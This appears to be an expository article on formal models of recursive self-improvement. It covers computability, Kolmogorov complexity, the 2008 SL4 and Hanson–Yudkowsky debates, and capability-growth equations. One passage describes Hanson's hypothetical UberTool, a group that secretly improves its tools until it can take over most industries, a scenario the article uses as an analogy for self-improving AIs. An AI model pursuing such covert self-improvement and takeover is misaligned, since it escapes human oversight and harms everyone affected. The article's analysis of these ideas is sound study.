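# Formal models of recursive self-improvement: the 2008 attempts and what computability theory makes of them

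## Programs, descriptions and complexity: the concepts needed

In recursive self-improvement, a program produces a better program, which produces a better one, and so on. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, exactly defines "a program that halts". In 2008, contributors to two AI mailing lists asked whether "a program that improves itself" could also be defined exactly.

The statistician I. J. Good argued for the possibility of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first such machine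 would be the last invention people need ever make. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles of its successors.

The argument includes no measure of design ability and no account of what one machine passes on to the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) called for precise definitions and distinguished three things that people confuse. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as when a virus disguises itself. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task. Recursive self-improvement, in Yampolskiy's strict sense, also requires the program to get better at improving itself. Stating any of this exactly requires knowing what a program is, what it means for one program to output another, and which facts about programs a program can determine.

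### Machines and their descriptions

The standard formal model of a program is the Turing machine, which Turing (1936) introduced in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states (q₁, q₂ and so on), and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

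Two rules are enough for a machine to print 010101… forever on an empty tape, if an empty square counts as 0. When it scans 0 in state q₁, it prints 0, moves right and goes to q₂. When it scans 0 in q₂, it prints 1, moves right and goes back to q₁. A record of the run at any moment consists of the tape contents, the position of the head and the internal state. Turing called this record the complete configuration. It is the machine's full state at that moment, and the label q₁ or q₂ is only one part of it.

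Turing wrote a machine's rules as a string of characters and turned that string into a number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, D followed by i copies of A stands for the internal state qᵢ, and D followed by j copies of C stands for the symbol numbered j. R means a move to the right, and a semicolon opens each rule. The first rule of the 0101… machine becomes ;DADDRDAA. Replacing each character with a digit (A with 1, C with 2, D with 3, R with 5, the semicolon with 7) gives 731335311, and the whole two-rule machine becomes 7313353117311332531. A description is a finite text or number, like these, that completely specifies a program.

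A universal machine is a fixed machine that runs any program given to it as a description. Turing designed one whose tape has two regions. The first holds the rules of the machine to imitate, and the second holds that machine's successive configurations. The universal machine finds the internal state and scanned symbol in the latest configuration, compares them with each rule until one matches, marks the change that rule prescribes, copies out the next configuration with the change made, and repeats. Programs and the data they produce are both strings of symbols on the same tape, so a program can take another program as input or produce one as output.

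Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. This lets readers think of ordinary source code wherever the theory refers to Turing machines. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so no real computer can compute a function that Turing machines cannot. Some functions that Turing machines can compute would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

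### Text and behaviour

Symbols on a tape represent numbers only by convention. The encyclopedia's example of an addition machine represents n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 starts as four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine erases the first one, changes the zero to a one and erases another one from the left. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7.

This machine always stops, but others stop only on some inputs. Consider a program that takes a number x, tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halts with output y as soon as y × y = x. It outputs 7 when given 49 but runs forever when given 50. Such a program computes a partial function, which has a value at some inputs and may have none at others. A function with a value at every input is called total.

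Since every program has a description, one can list all programs and number them. A program's number is called its index, and φₑ usually denotes the partial function that program number e computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes an index as a name for a program. Each such function has infinitely many indices, because a programmer can turn one program for it into another by adding 1 to the result and subtracting 1 again, into a third by adding and subtracting 2, and so on. This is called padding.

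Padding shows the difference between a program's text and its behaviour, which is important for self-improvement. The 0101… machine has an equivalent with four rules, two of which cover a situation that never arises on an empty tape. Its text is longer, with a description number of 40 digits instead of 19, but its behaviour is the same because it prints the same sequence. Running time is a third property, since two programs for the same function can differ enormously in speed. A program that rewrites itself changes its text but may compute just what it computed before, as Yampolskiy's disguised viruses do. Anyone who calls the new version better therefore has to say whether they mean its text, its behaviour or its running time.

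The s-m-n theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, is the simplest exact case of one program writing another. There is a procedure that takes any program with two inputs, x and y, together with a value for x, and outputs a new program that has that value built in and takes only y as input. Given the addition program and the number 3, it outputs a program that adds 3 to its input. (The letters come from Kleene's notation for the general case, where m inputs get fixed values and n remain open.) With source code, the procedure does little more than put the line "x = 3" at the top of the file. It edits the text without running it, so it always finishes, even if the program it edits would not. Much of the later theory depends on this theorem, including Kleene's recursion theorem, by which a program can use its own complete description.

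### What no program can decide

Program i halts on input n if φᵢ(n) has a value. The halting problem is to find a program that decides, for every i and n, whether program i halts on input n. No such program exists.

Suppose there were a program H that, given any pair (i, n), always stops and outputs 1 if program i halts on n and 0 if it does not. We could then use H to build a program G that takes one input, x. G runs H on (x, x) to determine whether program x halts when its input is its own index. If H outputs 0, G stops. If H outputs 1, G enters an endless loop. Since G is a program, it has an index, j. If G halts on j, then H must have output 0 on (j, j), which means that program j does not halt on j, but program j is G. If G runs forever on j, then H must have output 1, which means that G halts on j. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

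Turing's version differed slightly because his 1936 machines printed the digits of real numbers, and a machine working properly was supposed to run forever. He derived the contradiction in the same way, by applying a machine to its own description number.

So a property can have an exact definition even though no procedure decides it. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but if it never halts, we may never find out. It would therefore be unfair to reject a definition of self-improvement merely because no program can tell in every case whether a given program meets it, since the definition of halting would fail by the same standard.

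Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. If a property depends only on the partial function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. Correct addition is an example. For any x, the s-m-n theorem supplies a program that runs program x on input x and then adds its own two inputs. This program adds correctly if program x halts on x, and otherwise it outputs nothing. A general test for correct addition would therefore decide whether program x halts on x, the case on which H fails. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 500 characters. Nor does it cover questions with a time limit, such as whether a program halts on input 5 within a thousand steps, which can be settled by running the program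 for that many steps.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Arguments about self-improvement often turn on whether a program can produce something more complex than itself. The usual exact measure of complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, also called algorithmic complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x, where U is a fixed universal machine. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares it to the size of a compressed file, except that the definition involves only a decompressor. The definition doesn't require a way to find the shortest program, and it doesn't limit how long that program runs. A program's description is also a string, so programs have a Kolmogorov complexity too.

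The definition depends on a particular machine U, and another machine will give other values. The invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two universal machines, there is a constant such that the complexities they assign to any string differ by at most that constant. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, credits the theorem to Solomonoff in 1964, Kolmogorov in 1965 and Chaitin in 1969. Shen explains the proof through self-extracting archives. Someone who wants to send a compressed file to a friend without the right decompressor can put the decompressor in front of the file. In the same way, let v be a program for U that imitates another machine V. Any description that works on V will work on U with v in front of it, so the complexity on U exceeds the complexity on V by at most the length of v. The same argument works in the other direction.

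The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh small differences in complexity. If v is 5,000 bits long, a program may be ten bits more complex than its successor on one machine and less complex on another, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either machine. A claim that complexity rose by a few bits therefore has no meaning until the machine is specified.

Most strings do not compress, because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ − 1 strings with fewer than n bits, counting the empty one, and each describes at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ strings have complexity below n. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual bound, that at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings have complexity n − c or more.

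A string of a million zeros has a much lower complexity than almost any record of a million coin flips. A program for the zeros needs only the instruction to print zeros and the number of them. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) lists as a basic property that the complexity of a whole number n is at most log₂ n plus a constant, and one million takes 20 binary digits. The zeros therefore have a complexity of about 20 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction. A program for the coin flips can always contain the full record, which takes a million bits plus a constant. By the bound on proportions with c = 20, fewer than one record in a million has a complexity below 999,980 bits. The ratio between the two complexities depends on the length of the instruction, and so on the machine. If the instruction takes 180 bits, the zeros have a complexity of about 200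 bits and the flips are almost certain to be about 5,000 times as complex. This does not make the flips more useful, because high complexity in this sense means only that a string has no short description.

No program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and output the first with a complexity above one million. It would consist of the first program, a short loop and the number one million, perhaps 10,000 bits in all. This is a contradiction, because no program of a million bits or fewer can output a string with that complexity. If the first program were itself longer than a million bits, a higher threshold would restore the contradiction, since a threshold of m adds only about log₂ m bits to the second program. Shen points out that this argument is a formal version of the Berry paradox, in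 which the phrase "the smallest natural number that cannot be defined by twelve English words" defines that number in twelve words.

The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x). A searcher can run all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has output x so far. This number never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But in general the searcher can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running, and ruling that program out would require knowing that it will never halt with x as its output.

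Gregory Chaitin showed that proof is limited here too. For any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a number c such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n" when n is at least c. By Shen's rough estimate, c is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. A string produced by a million coin tosses will, with overwhelming probability, have complexity greater than 100,000, but no proof in arithmetic or set theory will establish this.

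## The 2008 question and the first models offered

SL4 was a mailing list for people interested in transhumanism and the technological singularity, the upheaval they expected once machines became more intelligent than humans. On 15 June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, asked its members whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, or RSI. He wanted a simulated environment in which agents improve their own intelligence or some other suitable quantity (*Is there a model for RSI?*, 2008). A commenter on *Optimization and the Singularity*, a blog post of the same month by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also hoped for formal models and asked for more precise definitions of "intelligence" and "self improvement".

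Mahoney ruled out genetic algorithms, in which a computer makes many randomly altered copies of a program, scores each copy with a fitness function, keeps the best ones and repeats. The programs get better, but a programmer chose the fitness function, which is not part of the programs. He also ruled out simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, writing that "they have to figure it out for themselves."

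Mahoney then listed arguments on both sides. One argument for RSI was that people improve themselves by studying and practising, though he doubted that this counts. Another was that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give computers the power of a human brain within a few decades, after which more intelligence should only require more hardware. Finally, he saw no cognitive limit that would stop people from understanding their own code, because evolution used about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce a brain that can learn about 10⁹ bits. However, these figures show only that the code would fit in a person's memory, and a program can be short enough to memorise even though nobody can work out whether it halts.

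Mahoney argued against recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the grounds that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc refuted this claim on the list a week later, and Thomas McCabe (2008) thought it irrelevant in any case. Mahoney also argued that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. This is false for a single skill, since people have written chess programs that beat their own programmers. It is harder to judge for general intelligence because nobody had a test to apply. Mahoney noted that we do not know how to test for an IQ above 200.

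His remaining argument was that he knew of no example of RSI, in humans, animals, machines or software, that did not work by evolution. If RSI is possible, he reasoned, people should be able to build a toy version in which simple agents, far less intelligent than humans, rewrite their own code in a simplified language and keep improving until they reach the computational limits of the simulation. If nobody can build even that, he asked, why believe that humanity is about to build the real thing? A toy version would have shown that the idea is coherent, but it would not have settled whether RSI is practical, since a process can work in a simplified language and fail in real software.

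### The record of failed attempts

AI researchers already called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the arguments for and against this view. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a research field, had listed self-improvement as one of seven aspects of the problem to study. Over the next half-century, according to Hall, the systems that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when people programmed them. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that searched for new concepts and new rules of thumb, came closest. Both worked well at first and then stopped making progress.

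Hall accepted the verdict for many particular programs and asked whether it holds for all possible ones. He used "universality", by analogy with universal machines, for a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. The ability to build an equal does not establish universality. If people build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably build another, and the series may stay at the same level forever. Greater speed does not establish universality either. Hall estimated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast and could read an average book in one second. It might still be unable to learn anything that a person could not learn given more time.

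Hall noted, as evidence against universality, that no known animal has it. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. Every learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others, and a stronger bias makes learning faster but less general. His evidence for universality included Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them and provably finds any regularity in any string. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He also noted that evolution faces the same search problem as AM, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not.

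Hall found the example of the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists are limited by memory, old age and fixed ideas, but there seems to be no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates a community of scientists. He concluded that universality is possible, and that any takeoff would be slower than others imagined, because it would need a community of AIs as capable as research scientists.

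Science has shown no bound in a few centuries, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The example also fits Mahoney's question badly, because scientists get information from outside through experiments. In June Mahoney had excluded only outside information on how to improve, which might allow science as an example. By September, in an exchange on SL4 with a member who signed as Denis (2008), he wanted to exclude all information not available at the start, and he listed evolution, human education and the development of culture among the things that are not RSI.

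### Agents that remove their own limits

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, answered Mahoney's challenge with a model of agents that start with artificial limits and improve themselves by removing them. Another member objected that the agents did not figure anything out for themselves. Armstrong admitted that the model was crude, but replied that "figuring out for themselves" was not clearly defined.

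On 20 June Mahoney offered a definition in which the parent alone decides the fitness of its children. He conceded that this might be unachievable in practice, since events beyond the parent's control can kill a child. The definition concerns who selects, and it permits random changes. In the same message, Mahoney considered a model in which an agent plays chess against a randomly altered copy of itself and the loser dies.

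It is unclear what counts as sole authority. Suppose a programmer moves the fitness function from a genetic algorithm into the code of the first parent, which then scores its own children and passes the function on to them unchanged. The parent now has sole authority, but the same candidates receive the same scores as before. Whether the process counts as RSI depends on where someone draws the program's boundary and whether a child may alter the function it inherits, and Mahoney specifies neither.

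He objected that the process in Armstrong's model is not RSI unless the limited agents can determine whether their offspring still have the limitation. He also objected that the agents can never become more intelligent than the unlimited agents the designer made them from.

A chess program illustrates both objections. Suppose a program looks ten moves ahead, and its designer limits it by adding the line "depth = 3". The limited program outputs a copy with 4 in place of 3, that copy outputs one with 5, and so on. The agents can easily check whether the limit is gone if they know which line to read, but they know that only because the designer told them. If they have to establish it from how the offspring behaves in every possible position, the task may be far beyond them. The series stops at 10, where it has recovered the original program. A program that could write 11 would surpass the original,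 but it would be doing more than removing a limit, and the designer would have to explain where the further improvements come from.

Armstrong thought he had shown that RSI is possible for "dumb models" and that intelligence above the human level can be measured approximately, but he acknowledged that he had nothing to connect the two. Mahoney also doubted the measures. Members had suggested winning an election or producing a blockbuster film as tests, and he replied that large groups of people judge both, and that these groups are collectively more intelligent than any individual. Such tests cannot detect an intelligence greater than that of humanity as a whole.

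### Growth equations

Other people modelled self-improvement with equations for how fast a quantity such as "capability" grows, without representing agents or programs. Yudkowsky did so in December 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

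Yudkowsky compared two ways of using the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total received after t years is y = mt. An investor who reinvests it earns interest on the interest, so the amount accumulated grows in proportion to its current size: dy/dt = my. The solution is exponential, y = y₀eᵐᵗ, where y₀ is the starting amount. On this analogy, an AI that improves its own ability to make improvements would resemble the second investor.

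Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrated the analogy with figures for an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent interest. If the investor reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, the holding grows at 4 per cent a year, as 100,000 × e^(0.04t), and reaches about $332,000 after 30 years. If the investor spends all the interest, the bonds are still worth $100,000 after 30 years and have paid $150,000 in interest. The constant m is $5,000 a year in the equation for spending and 4 per cent a year in the equation for reinvestment. So the equation for a process without feedback does not determine how strong the feedback would be if someone added it.

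Feedback also has to be repeatable. Yudkowsky imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Total earnings after t years rise from $100,000t to $100,500t, which is still a straight line. To test for a sustained loop, he proposed giving the friend an extra $10,000 and seeing whether later earnings rise as a result. He compared the single bond to an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code. Such a compiler can make itself perhaps 50 per cent faster by translating its own source code. But the faster compiler produces the same translations as the old one, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

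At the other extreme, he supposed that chip designers were software running on the chips they design. If chip speed doubles every 18 months of the designers' working time, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes 9, and the one after that 4½. The sum 18 + 9 + 4½ + … never exceeds 36 months, so speed would become infinite within three years. In continuous form, with y for the designers' accumulated working time, the equation is dy/dt = eʸ and its solution y = −ln(C − t) reaches infinity at the finite time C. Physics does not allow infinite computation in finite time, and Yudkowsky did not believe this would happen. He offered the example only to show how much a strong feedback loop changes the shape of a curve.

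He also did not think that solving the simpler equations could yield "anything like a description of a self-improving AI", because real progress would include jumps, bottlenecks and sudden gains in resources, which feedback would amplify. He therefore made only the qualitative prediction that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve explosively, and that the conditions for anything in between are very narrow.

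In February 2009, Johnicholas Hines posted six such models to SL4 in *simplistic models of capability growth*. He wanted people to be able to ask one another which model they had in mind, and to answer with equally concrete ones. Five of the six appear below. In them, c is capability, c₀ is its starting value, E is an engineer's effort, and the other letters, except m, are positive constants.

| Assumption | Equation | Solution | What remains undefined |
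|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer does all the work | dc/dt = aE | c = c₀ + aEt | The units of effort and capability |
| The system improves itself | dc/dt = bc | c = c₀e^(bt) | How capability turns into improvements |
| Each gain is harder than the last | dc/dt = g/c | c = √(c₀² + 2gt) | Why gains become harder at this rate |
| The system contributes only above a threshold T | dc/dt = aE up to T, and aE + bc above it | A straight line up to T, then exponential growth | What changes in the system at T |
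| The system can speed up only one of its two parts | c = 1/(1/n + 1/m), dm/dt = kc | m grows without limit, while c approaches n | Which part the system cannot change, and why |

In the last model, n is the speed of the system's fixed part and m is the speed of its modifiable part, and every step of work must pass through both. If n is 100, raising m to 100 gives a total speed of 50, raising it to 900 gives 90, and raising it to 9,900 gives 99. The system keeps improving itself forever, but its total speed never reaches 100.

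Hines thought that most talk about artificial general intelligence relied on the threshold model. Suppose that capability c starts at 0, an engineer adds one unit a year, the threshold T is 10, and b is 0.2 a year. For ten years capability rises in a straight line. When it passes 10, growth jumps from 1 unit a year to 3, because the system now contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units a year. From then on c = 15e^(0.2(t − 10)) − 5, which gives about 106 in year 20 and about 814 in year 30. With a threshold of 50, capability in year 30 would be only 30. Nobody could tell these two futures apart from records of the first ten years, since both follow the same line until year 10. Anyone forecasting with this model needs a reason for the value of T that does not come from the growth curve.

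A more basic problem with the equations is that nobody has defined a unit of capability. Suppose a chess program looks one move further ahead every year. If each position allows about thirty moves, the program examines about thirty times as many positions each year. Its capability grows linearly if we measure it in moves ahead and exponentially if we measure it in positions, so the engineer's equation and the self-improvement equation could both describe it. "Exponential self-improvement" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale, much as a difference of a few bits in Kolmogorov complexity means nothing until someone fixes the universal machine. Hines also pointed out that all his models have a single dimension, so they cannot represent a system that gets better at chess but no better at learning.

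In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky agreed with an earlier survey by Anders Sandberg that people had proposed several formulas for sharp accelerations in economic or technological growth, but had made very little attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally.

### Hanson's doubts and the strength of feedback

Hanson questioned whether "recursion" was a useful concept. In November 2008 he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and continue in secret until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to such a plan. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to make itself more productive, including at building tools. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed in the 1970s. Hanson concluded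 that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ideas, and asked why a small group of AIs would do better than UberTool. In 2010 he added a comparison with cities, saying that they work well because people have got many details right and that nobody could make them vastly better with a single theory.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback was too weak, because Engelbart's inventions sped up his own engineering only a little. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the difference between Engelbart and a self-improving AI one of degree rather than kind, and the debaters had no measurements of how strong the feedback was in any AI.

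In *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson objected more generally that new abstractions are easy to invent, so people should show that an abstraction gives useful insight into familiar cases before applying it to a distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do so. His rule can therefore keep people from anticipating something really new, but that is no reason to trust any particular untested equation.

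In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson pointed out that "recursive" could mean two things. It could mean that growth accelerates, which leaves open whether any given scenario is recursive. It could also mean that several factors each encourage the next in a loop, but some loops of this kind produce no acceleration, so whether growth accelerates would then be an open question. Yudkowsky rejected both meanings. He used "adding a recursion" to mean replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), so the term described a difference between two versions of a system. Hanson also found the model "extremely stark" because it left out the usual elements of even the simplest models of economic growth.

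The same comments contain a rare attempt to estimate the strength of a real feedback loop. Yudkowsky had guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, Moore's law would hardly slow down, with a doubling perhaps every 19 months instead of every 18. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed. He wrote that engineers there relied on simulations to design chips, and that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster, although the physical experiments behind new manufacturing processes would speed up much less. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily the work depended on simulation. Two informed people had reached very different estimates of the same loop, and no equation could have shown which was right.

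By 2026 people still disagreed about what "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) meant. In July two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a note on a paper they had written with seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They found that some people use the term whenever AI capabilities feed back into AI development, while others require growth faster than exponential, or development without any human involvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly enough to include cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. The two METR researchers kept the term in their title but decided not to use it in a technical sense. Instead, they ask how strong the feedback effects are and whether they are enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

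This choice removes the ambiguity Hanson had complained about and turns the dispute into one about measurement, but the authors describe their estimates as very loose. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

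Measuring feedback suits a forecaster, who can treat a laboratory and its AI systems as a single process with inputs and outputs. Mahoney had asked for something else, a process whose every step a machine could carry out. Such a model has no use for a bare quantity called capability. It has to specify:

- the description of the first program, and how that program produces a successor, meaning the program it outputs as its replacement, including whether the successor can be more complex and how a program gets hold of its own text to copy or change;
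- a goal function, which gives a number to each output, and an improvement relation, the rule that says when one program counts as better than another;
- the state, so that it is clear whether a successor starts from its text alone or also keeps its parent's memory;
- any outside information, meaning data that reaches the process after the start;
- the successor set, from which each program may choose its successor, and the way it searches that set;
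- a certifier, a procedure that always halts and accepts or rejects each proposed successor.

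## Whether a machine can output a more complex machine

Mahoney's first argument against recursive self-improvement in June 2008 was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." He gave no proof. The claim counts against self-improvement only if a better program must be more complex, and he did not argue for that. Peter de Blanc disproved the claim, but only by a small margin, and people still argue about whether better programs must be more complex.

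The notes *Recursion theorem* present a paradox based on a similar intuition. If a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes, then no machine can make a copy of itself, yet living things reproduce. Mahoney's claim is weaker because it allows a machine to output one of equal complexity, so an exact copy doesn't contradict it.

### De Blanc's counterexample

Another member, Mark Nuzzolilo, had assumed Mahoney's claim in his own argument. De Blanc replied on 22 June with a machine that outputs a copy of itself, except that the model number in the copy's memory is one higher. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a machine exists. Machine 1 therefore outputs machine 2, which outputs machine 3, and so on forever.

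Let K be the complexity of machine 1. A machine has complexity K or less only if some program of at most K bits outputs its description. Fewer than 2^(K+1) programs are that short, so only finitely many machines have complexity K or less. But the line contains infinitely many different machines, because no two have the same model number, so some have complexity greater than K. Let machine N be the earliest of these. It can't be machine 1, whose complexity is exactly K, so it has a parent, machine N − 1. The parent has complexity K or less, and it outputs a machine with complexity greater than K.

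The proof shows that N is at most 2^(K+1) but does not identify N. If K is large, no one can prove which machine in the line N is, by Chaitin's theorem.

The same counting argument gives the stronger result that the descendants' complexity eventually exceeds any given level and stays above it. This is because only finitely many machines lie at or below that level, and each appears in the line only once. Even so, every machine does the same thing as the first, except that it writes a different number.

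### How fast complexity can grow

Thomas McCabe accepted the counterexample two days later and stated the theorem that Mahoney's claim resembles: the complexity of a function's output is at most the sum of the complexities of the function and the input, plus a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives this as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. To prove it, we join a shortest program for x to a shortest program for f and add a few instructions that apply f to x. The result is a program for f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer.

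When a machine outputs a successor without any input, x is the parent's description and f is the operation of running a program and collecting its output. This operation is the same for every parent, so K(f) is a constant. A successor can therefore be more complex than its parent by at most a constant number of bits.

If that constant were 100 bits, one might expect n generations to add up to 100n bits. The true limit is much lower, because a description of generation n doesn't have to describe the generations in between. It needs the seed (the first program), the number n, and a loop that runs the current program and replaces it with its output n − 1 times. With Mₙ for the nth program, this gives

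K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

The term log₂ n accounts for the binary digits of n. The next term accounts for the bits that mark where n ends and the seed begins, since the description is one unbroken string of bits. One method is to put the number of digits in front of n, write each digit of that count twice, and end the count with the unequal pair 01. The count has about log₂ log₂ n digits, and doubling them makes 2 log₂ log₂ n. The bound holds for a closed line, one that receives no outside information and makes no random choices.

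In his survey, Yampolskiy reports the same result from a later paper by Mahoney, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, which gives the complexity of the nth program as O(log n). This notation drops constants, and the seed's complexity is constant for any one line of programs, so the formula omits it even if the seed is a million bits long. Yampolskiy also repeats the June 2008 objection without mentioning de Blanc's refutation.

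Suppose the seed is an incompressible program of 1,000,000 bits, and consider generations numbered just under 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. A line that produced a billion generations a second would take almost 600 years to get there. A typical number of this size has 64 binary digits and no pattern. Encoding it takes 64 bits for the digits and 2 × 6 = 12 bits to mark where they end, so such a generation has a complexity of at most about 1,000,076 bits plus a constant. The gain of 76 bits is less than a hundredth of one per cent, and it may well be smaller than the constant.

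In de Blanc's line, most of these generations gain about 64 bits, give or take a constant. A description of the machine yields both the seed and the model number, and for most 64-digit numbers, knowing the seed doesn't help shorten the number. Generation 2⁶⁴ is an exception because the expression "2 to the power 64" requires only the exponent, which has seven binary digits. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives a more extreme example, a small Turing machine that prints 3↑↑↑3 ones, a number far too large to write out in digits. Complexity therefore falls by roughly 50 bits from a typical 64-digit generation to generation 2⁶⁴, again give or take a constant. It rises and falls along the line depending on whether the model number has a short description.

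To gain 1,000 bits beyond the constant, a closed line needs at least about 2⁹⁸⁰ generations, which no physical process could complete. Mahoney's claim was false, but the growth he overlooked is negligible in practice. The objection now depends on whether a program must become more complex to improve.

### Complexity and ability

According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney took the O(log n) result to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. This is correct for one kind of knowledge. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a closed program cannot work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it writes. But people also gain knowledge by calculating. A table of the best move in every chess position has low complexity, because a short program could eventually generate it from the rules by exhaustive search. Anyone who had the table would know far more about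 chess than someone who had only read the rules.

McCabe made a similar point about hardware. He thought that the complexity of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but that their usefulness and capacity for thought could differ by more. If the PCs are exact copies, the difference in complexity is even smaller than he suggested, since "a billion of these" adds only about 30 bits and a constant to the description of one. His other reason for dismissing the issue was that any real device receives very complex input.

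John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines from the late 1940s, used "complexity" in a different sense. He believed that machines below a critical size can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make machines more complex than themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he had no clear definition of this threshold, but counted an object as highly complex if it could do very difficult and involved things. The paper proposes to measure the threshold by the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. That gives the threshold an exact meaning, but it would be a mistake to measure the later growth in the same way. A closed line of machines gains almost no description length, but this bound doesn't rule out explosive growth in von Neumann's sense of complexity.

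*Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) was the fullest reply of the period. It responds to the argument that a closed system cannot increase its complexity, so an AI would need a rich supply of sensory data to improve. Yudkowsky accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. He stated the premise slightly too strongly, because he left out the logarithmic term.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, an estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the highest-scoring one. The winner might be very intricate, but it is no more complex, apart from a constant, than the program that defines the simulation and the scoring rule. Specifying an arbitrary organism would take about 146 more bits, to give its position in the list. The winner doesn't need those bits because the scoring rule identifies it, so on this measure it can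 be simpler than a randomly chosen organism. Yudkowsky also noted that the fastest way to raise the system's complexity would be to change the organisms at random. Changes made for a purpose add less, because a description of the purpose can replace a list of the changes.

He then examined the ability that most plausibly depends on complexity, solving the halting problem for all programs up to some length. No program can do this for lengths much greater than its own complexity. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits could decide halting for every program of up to 2,000 bits. A slightly longer program could use it to find which of those programs halt, run them, and output the first string that none of them outputs. That string would have a complexity above 2,000 bits, but a program of little more than 1,000 bits would have output it, which is a contradiction.

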